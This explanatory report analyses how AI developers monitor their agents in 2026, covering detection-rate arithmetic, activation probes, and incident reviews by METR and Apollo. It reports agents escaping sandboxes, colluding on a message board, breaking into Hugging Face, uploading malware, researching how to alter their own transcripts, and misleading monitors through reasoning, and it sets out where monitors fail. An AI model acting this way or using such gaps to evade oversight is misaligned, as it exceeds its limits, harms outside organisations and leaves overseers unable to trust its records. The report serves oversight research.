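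Each step in the second case could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole session so far and can pause it for the user to check. To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards. These safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity.

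This is useful evidence that OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about. It is weaker evidence about the monitor's detection rate, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like those in the test. OpenAI also points out that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because the recreated environment is imperfect. If the model behaves well the second time, the monitor has nothing to detect.

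The severity ratings are open to question too. One miss rated "low-severity" was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. Rating misses by their results makes sense for an incident log, but a test of a monitor should also consider what the action could have done.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. It also said that it had made the first version deliberately conservative and was tuning the system to interrupt users less. Live traffic quickly shows the benefit of loosening a monitor, because users complain less about unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't show any extra misses. Operators should therefore repeat the replay and planted-case tests each time they loosen a monitor.

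### How much activity the monitor sees

If *c* is the share of harmful activity that passes through a monitor and *d* is its detection rate there, the overall detection rate is

$$d_{\text{overall}}=c\,d$$

Operators usually report the share of all activity that they monitor, which equals *c* only if harm is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. The 0.1% of OpenAI's coding traffic that was not monitored came mainly from custom or local set-ups. These set-ups are not a random sample of traffic, and an agent trying to avoid the monitor would have a reason to use one. Of 10 million sessions, 0.1% is 10,000, which is ten times the number of moderate alerts.

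Coverage also depends on what counts as relevant activity. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring with access to its code and staff. One of their main aims was to estimate what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

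Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports the estimates. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 99.2% of internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the Responses API, an interface through which programs call OpenAI's models, the figure was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. (This estimate covers only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.)

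The March figure and these estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they refer to different dates and partly to different traffic. But someone who read only that OpenAI monitored over 99.9% of its coding traffic could easily have concluded that it monitored nearly all its agents. At 75% coverage, a monitor that detected 90% of harmful activity in the traffic it saw would detect 67.5% overall, even if the unmonitored agents were no more likely to misbehave than the monitored ones. Sessions counted as "eligible" can also go unmonitored if the software fails.

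These estimates describe the system on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that the exercise did not establish the coverage of the expanded system.

### Delay and cost in OpenAI's August 2026 system

OpenAI described the expansion in August, a few weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run or other model run that used tools. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might have critical cyber capabilities, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

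The new system is a cascade. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute as a case escalates. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

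OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Up to an hour can therefore pass between the first signal and a pause, even if everyone meets the targets. The long-running model took that long to find the weakness in its sandbox. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds could run 360 commands in that time. But the rule makes a pause the default when the evidence is unclear, so an inconclusive investigation can't leave the agent running indefinitely.

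Both figures are targets, and an outsider would learn more from a record of actual delays. The record should include the slowest cases, because the average delay could be low even if one alert in 20 waited until morning. It should also measure each delay from the harmful action, because OpenAI's first limit excludes the time before the system detects something. SecurityBrief New Zealand made a related point about the March system, which checked actions after the agent had taken them. With less delay, OpenAI could eventually check actions before the agent carries them out.

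OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. Probes need very little compute, so the investigators probably account for nearly all of it. If they examined 5% of activity, for example, they would use about four times as much compute on it as the agents did. OpenAI's 20% is far more than the 0.8% or so estimated above for Anthropic's cascade, but Anthropic's classifier decides whether to stop one answer, while OpenAI's investigators have to work out what an agent was doing over a long session.

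By October, OpenAI had divided the system into four layers, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes, a model that reviews what the probes pass on, an agent that investigates further, and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming, and audits of current internal traffic. The audits are the most valuable addition for estimating missed cases, provided that they also sample sessions that no layer flagged.

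### Translating activations into text

An activation probe returns a score for a type of harm that its developers chose in advance. Anthropic has developed a tool that instead describes activations in words, which could reveal problems nobody had trained a probe to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the language model they want to study:

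1. The first copy receives the activations for one token and writes a description of them.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.
3. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

The description has to carry information about the activations, because the second copy has no other input. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but the researchers found that the descriptions read as plausible explanations and became more informative during training on three Claude models.

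The researchers used the tool in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would have missed this. They supported these findings with independent methods, which matters because a fluent description can be wrong.

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, a review of recent research, warns that the descriptions invent specific details. Recurring themes are more trustworthy. If a description mentions a plan to steal a particular file, for example, a reviewer should treat it as a reason to check what the agent did with its files, not as proof of a plan. The results also depend on which layer the activations come from.

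In December 2026, Lindsey said that one of the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team was monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. For this monitoring, the descriptions are more useful for raising suspicions than for clearing a model, because a tool that gets details wrong may also omit a problem.

The tool writes hundreds of tokens to describe the activations for a single token, so running it on every token would take far more compute than generating the model's own answers. Operators therefore have to choose which tokens to translate. If they translate only the tokens that a probe flags, the descriptions can help reviewers understand the probe's alarms but won't reveal the cases it missed. Translating a small random sample as well could reveal some of those cases.

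## Incident reports on monitoring failures

An incident report follows one failure from start to finish, whereas statistics from live traffic average over millions of sessions, most of them uneventful. The report can prove that a failure is possible and show where things went wrong, but it can't show how often such failures happen.

Monitoring can fail in four ways:

- **Missing coverage:** no monitor was watching the activity.
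- **Missed detection:** a monitor read the activity and raised no alarm.
- **Late response:** a monitor raised an alarm, but people dismissed it or acted too late.
- **Broken equipment:** the monitor, its logs or the signal it reads did not work as the operator believed.

Most research on probes and text monitors focuses on reducing missed detections. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, other monitoring failures caused more of the damage than missed detections did.

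### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and it relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. Agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

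OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the benchmark scored them.

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, shows that people had noticed parts of this weeks earlier:

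| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team saw some of this and some message-board activity around the same time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
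| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared software service they had taken over | An alert led responders to the takeover. They shut the service down and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research computers | A security tool raised an alert. OpenAI stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

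The monitor worked as intended, raising an alert in June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders had also worked out that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network. In July they fixed the weaknesses they had found, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. The agents regained internet access the day after testing resumed.

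The alert that finally led OpenAI to Hugging Face was partly luck, because it concerned an attack on OpenAI's own computers that played no part in the break-in. Without it, OpenAI might have had to wait to hear from Hugging Face, which had already found traces of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

None of these alerts came from a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors but had concentrated them on the coding agents its staff use, not on research runs like this one. In its later statement on pacing model development, described in the previous section, OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring had not covered all runs that used tools. The high coverage it had reported in March was for internal coding traffic only, so it was not evidence that the agents in this evaluation were monitored.

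OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR quotes one agent as writing, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI is again judging a monitor on a failure it already knows about. To judge the monitor, an outsider would also need to know how often it pages staff about ordinary hacking tests, where alarming reasoning is normal.

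Paging staff earlier would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run, which nobody did in June. OpenAI's replacement system makes pausing the default. The company is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, deciding who may pause a run, and building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the responsible family of models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use. A company can't be sure that it monitors all its running models unless it has a full list of them.

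### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. The six runs belonged to three incidents, each affecting a different organisation, and the earliest dated from April.

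The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left the connection open. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach. Anthropic notified the organisations three days after it found the incidents, so nearly all of the delay was in detecting them.

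The main failure was incomplete coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had built up monitoring for its internal coding agents but had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, and for the rest it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

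Such a sample can easily miss a rare problem. If a company reviews 5% of its transcripts, for example, the chance that it picks at least one of six affected runs is

$$1-0.95^{6}\approx 26\%$$

Each of these runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

The first search was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while assembling material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

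Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### Replaying the incidents through other monitors

Anthropic also tested whether monitors it uses elsewhere would have caught the first three incidents. It tried three kinds:

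- Cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking.
- Auto mode, which checks each action that the coding agent Claude Code proposes and can block it.
- An offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact and consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with special instructions, followed by a filter.

The table gives the share of each model's actions or turns that the monitor would have flagged.

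| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | about 1% | about 50% | caught the incident, but only because of what the model wrote |

The cyber classifiers look best, but Anthropic can't use them in cybersecurity tests because they react to any kind of hacking and would stop legitimate tests too.

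The offline monitor's result for Mythos 5 is the clearest missed detection in these incidents. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public collection of Python packages. PyPI's own security software removed it less than an hour later, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat its actions as permitted. When Anthropic gave the monitor the transcript without the model's reasoning, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50%.

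Removing the reasoning is not a general solution, however. The monitor caught the internal research model because the model's reasoning described the harm it had caused, and it would probably have missed the incident without that reasoning. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and raise an alarm if either version flags a run, but this would require more computation and produce more false alarms.

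The reasoning in this incident was long and explicit but misled the monitor, whereas the chain-of-thought results described earlier mostly concern reasoning that is too short or uninformative. Anthropic doubts that the reasoning fully reflected what the model had worked out. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

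No monitor like the one in these replays was running during the Mythos 5 run, so the first failure was missing coverage. If Anthropic had fixed only the coverage, by applying this offline monitor to its evaluations, the incident would probably still have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors evaluations in real time. If a model tries to get out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the classifier reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, though the company designed it with those incidents in mind. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation begins. That check alone could have prevented the July incidents.

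### Forms on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four groups of unintended actions by Claude. These included submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to get data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and considers the behaviour much less serious than the July incidents.

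An ordinary action, such as filling out a web form, can cause harm. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that Claude filled out a form there saying it might have information about one of the killings.

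Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The police had treated the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm to an investigation, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

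The 81 days include the time taken to detect the tip and to report it. Detection probably took much of that time, since in July Anthropic was still reviewing only a sample of most evaluations after the fact.

A classifier for dangerous content might not have helped, because filling out a form is one of the most common things a web agent does. Submitting this form was harmful because the website was real and the information was false. A simple rule that stopped test agents from submitting anything to a real website would have prevented it. Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

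### Faults in the equipment

Fewer of the published failures involve technical faults. The best-documented of these concerns the chain of thought, which reasoning monitors read. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally used the model's chain of thought. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations and froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software.

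Such a fault is hard to notice from the monitor's output because the monitor keeps running, its log looks normal, and fewer alarms could just as well mean that the model has improved. To detect it, an operator would have to check the training software or track monitorability with tests like OpenAI's.

A second possible fault is a log that doesn't match what the agent did. METR reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false parts, though only on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. METR did not check OpenAI's claims, but both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR examined.

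Even a small amount of falsification matters to an operator, for the same reason that the incomplete logs described earlier do. The operator could check for it against a separate record that the agent can't reach, such as a log of network connections.

### What a better classifier would have fixed

| Failure | Type | Would a better classifier have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the ExploitGym runs | missing coverage | no |
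| Staff let the tests continue after the June alert | late response | probably not, since they already knew about the message board |
| Anthropic reviewed only a sample of most evaluations | missing coverage | no |
| Anthropic's first search overlooked the January incident | missing coverage | no, it never examined those transcripts |
| The offline monitor believed Mythos 5's reasoning in a replay | missed detection | yes |
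| Nobody stopped the false police tip | probably missing coverage | no, but a simple rule would have |
| Anthropic accidentally trained on chains of thought | broken equipment | no |

In the previous section, coverage *c* times the detection rate *d* gave the overall detection rate. The probability that an operator stops a harmful action in time has two more factors:

$$P(\text{stopped})=c\,w\,d\,r$$

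Here *w* is the probability that the equipment works on covered activity, and *r* is the probability that people respond in time to a correct alarm. With *c* = 0.6, *w* = 0.95, *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, the operator stops 23% of harmful actions. A perfect classifier would raise this to 29%, full coverage to 38%, and always responding in time to 46%.

This understates the value of a better classifier in one respect. Fewer false alarms give staff more time for each alarm and more reason to take it seriously, so a better classifier can also raise *r*. By spring 2026, for example, automated monitors at Anthropic were flagging flawed training environments faster than people could deal with them, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives. As a result, the flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now trying to make the flags more precise and is tightening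 the criteria for dismissing one.

A better classifier can also make wider coverage practical, since an operator can't put a monitor on every hacking test if it raises an alarm in all of them. Anthropic's cyber classifiers have this limitation, so a classifier that distinguished authorised hacking from attacks on outsiders would have been useful in July. But for the failures in the table, it would have been quicker to apply an existing monitor to more runs, or to give on-call staff a clear rule about when to stop a run.

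### Missing denominators and undetected incidents

These conclusions rest on a small number of cases that companies chose to publish. Anthropic withheld names and details from its October report, partly because the organisations involved asked it to. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes, so the account of who noticed what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Unpublished examples can also change an assessment, as they did when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

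The first account of an incident can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, after further tests, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Incident reports rarely include the number of occasions on which the same incident could have happened. One exception comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs are independent.

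Anthropic's first review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not comparable because the institute gave one model one type of challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic's review covered many models and tasks. Neither rate measures how often monitoring fails, since calculating that would require knowing how many harmful actions monitors should have caught.

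Nobody knows how many incidents remain undetected. The known ones came to light because Hugging Face noticed an intruder, OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. Victims cannot be relied on to notice intrusions, since at least two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not.

Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts is the best evidence that the company has no more incidents of this kind. The scan found all four known incidents again, but even if those four were a random sample, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate would be only 47%, by the same calculation as for OpenAI's employee reports. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic already knew about them and designed the scan to search for signs of internet access, which all four had in common. The first stage could have missed an agent that misused one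 of Anthropic's internal systems without using the internet.

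## Outside review and legal duties

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies whose monitoring failed. A developer decides which records to search and which examples to publish, and it has commercial reasons to describe its safeguards favourably. Outside reviewers can correct some of this, but only as far as their access allows.

### What an outsider can check

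| What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The published report | whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence |
| The internal version | whether the published version leaves out anything important |
| Raw records, code and staff | whether the figures are right, such as the share of activity that monitors see |
| Live systems, over several months | whether the company does what it describes when it hasn't prepared for a visit |

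Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is far too late, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also can't establish whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments, or how its staff respond to an alarm, because those are facts about the company, not the model.

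Even a modest review can find errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on models that automate research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one, and thought the survey was too small to provide much evidence. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

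A request for records can lead a developer to discover an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth cybersecurity incident while assembling transcripts for METR.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report, which covers February to July and runs to 186 pages, in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse.

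Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harmful things unnoticed).
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
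4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the context-dependent kind.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one if a model is misaligned everywhere.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats that matter.
8. The risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

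Monitoring mainly supports claims 5 and 6. Anthropic is noticeably less confident about claim 6, which covers the case where its alignment training has failed most badly.

METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusions.

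METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and to Anthropic's alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

So METR and Anthropic agree on the rating but not on how well the evidence supports it. The difference matters because the reason for a low rating determines how long it lasts. As a rough model, a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that is misaligned enough to try, and that gets past the safeguards. If *a*, *m* and *g* are the probabilities of these three steps, each given the ones before it, then

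$$P(\text{catastrophe})=a\,m\,g$$

Suppose one analyst relies on limited capabilities and uses 2%, 20% and 50%, while another relies on safeguards and uses 50%, 20% and 2%. Both get 0.2%. Now suppose a new model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, and nothing else changes. The risk rises to 10% for the analyst who relied on limited capabilities, but only to 0.4% for the one who relied on safeguards. (These numbers are invented. METR and Anthropic did not use them.)

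METR's reason is close to Anthropic's first claim, and it may already be weaker than it was in July because Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2. As described earlier, this model is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, an ability that would help a model act unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in its report, where it lists among the limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

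The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have reached this finding themselves. It is also hard to use, because the public doesn't learn how much weaker the monitoring is or in which settings. A developer may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since a list of what its monitors miss would help attackers.

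Reading the internal report also has limits, because any monitoring gap that Anthropic failed to notice would be missing from both versions.

### Closer access, more redactions

Anthropic has since given METR much closer access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six people from METR can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and they have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

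It can still redact confidential information. The first results concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

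In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access to the private report made a clear difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording may have been accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

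Closer access therefore doesn't automatically give the public more evidence, and it can widen the gap between what the reviewer knows and what everyone else can check. A statement about redactions helps to some extent. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A reader can then treat the published evidence as a fair basis for those conclusions. For the October assessment of research speed, a reader mostly has to trust METR.

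### Apollo's claims about monitoring

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work within a developer and try to verify or falsify specific claims it makes about safety. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė and Hobbhahn, 2026), dated 19 November, applies the idea to the monitors that watch a company's internal agents. The first three of its six proposed claims concern coverage, capability and trust.

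To test whether monitors are deployed across all internal deployment contexts, an evaluator needs a list of running models from a source other than the monitoring team, such as records of which jobs used the company's AI chips. The evaluator can then draw jobs at random and look for each one in the monitor's logs. If all of 300 sampled jobs are there, coverage is at least 99% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for OpenAI's employee reports.

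A company can't easily produce this evidence from a report alone. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's staff overlooked a version of the models responsible that was still in use. Even 99% coverage could leave out the few jobs that matter most, so the evaluator should also look at what the missing jobs have in common.

**The capability claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment if one occurred.** A rogue deployment is, roughly, a model running inside the company without authorisation or outside its controls. The natural evidence is a set of staged cases that the monitoring team has not seen. An outsider is well placed to write them, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested new monitors on incidents they already knew about. The evaluator would also need the monitor's false positive rate on ordinary work, because a monitor that flags everything would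 catch every staged case.

Jotautaitė and Hobbhahn point out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a fault in training could affect both the agent and the monitor that checks it. To test whether the monitor can be trusted, an evaluator could give a sample of the transcripts it has checked to human reviewers and to another company's model, and look for cases that only the developer's monitor cleared. The evaluator could also examine how the developer trained the monitor and who can change its instructions or logs. Agreement between monitors is weaker evidence than it seems, because models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

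The proposal also covers whether the company would appropriately report incidents it had noticed. An evaluator could compare the company's internal list of incidents with what it told regulators, affected organisations and the public. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about a false tip, and this comparison would show whether delays of that length are normal.

The version of *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* on Apollo's own site (Jotautaitė, 2026) explicitly excludes containment, such as sandboxes and measures that block an action. Good results on Apollo's claims would be evidence that a company notices a rogue agent, but not that it can stop one in time, which is a large omission if the agent acts quickly.

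### The pilot at OpenAI

Apollo Research will test only part of this at OpenAI. On 16 November, it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether evaluations can bring it out, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether reasoning about it would be detectable.

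These four areas are closer to the claims in Apollo Research's earlier proposal, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), than to the six monitoring claims. None directly addresses whether monitors cover every internal deployment. The pilot may still reveal gaps in coverage, since Apollo can't rule out subversion in activity that nobody recorded.

The amount of access is in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI said Apollo would get access to models, training records and monitoring information, along with staff support and computing resources. Apollo considers the terms too narrow for a credible embedded evaluation. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI saw the pilot as a look at only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI may remove confidential information from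 the final report, but Apollo can publicly describe any limits on its work.

That right is valuable because, if Apollo finds no subversion, readers will need to know which models and records it examined before they can judge whether the result is informative.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, the research organisation Transluce, is to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised in September.

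The pilots are also short, and a four-month study of one model can't show whether monitoring still works after the next model arrives. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly, a clear route for raising urgent concerns, and coverage of at least three areas: agent monitoring, the security controls and permissions of internal agents, and model alignment. All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, so it matters what the law would require if a company withdrew it.

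### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that lawmakers know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules. The law therefore lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives government bodies powers to check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

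In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

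The Act's strictest rules for such models concern "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
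|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| General plan | publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | under the code, write a safety and security framework and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| For each new model | publish a report that summarises the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | under the code, give the AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk |
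| Internal use | send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | limited, because the Act mainly concerns models on the EU market |
| Incidents | report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | report serious incidents without undue delay; the code sets first deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

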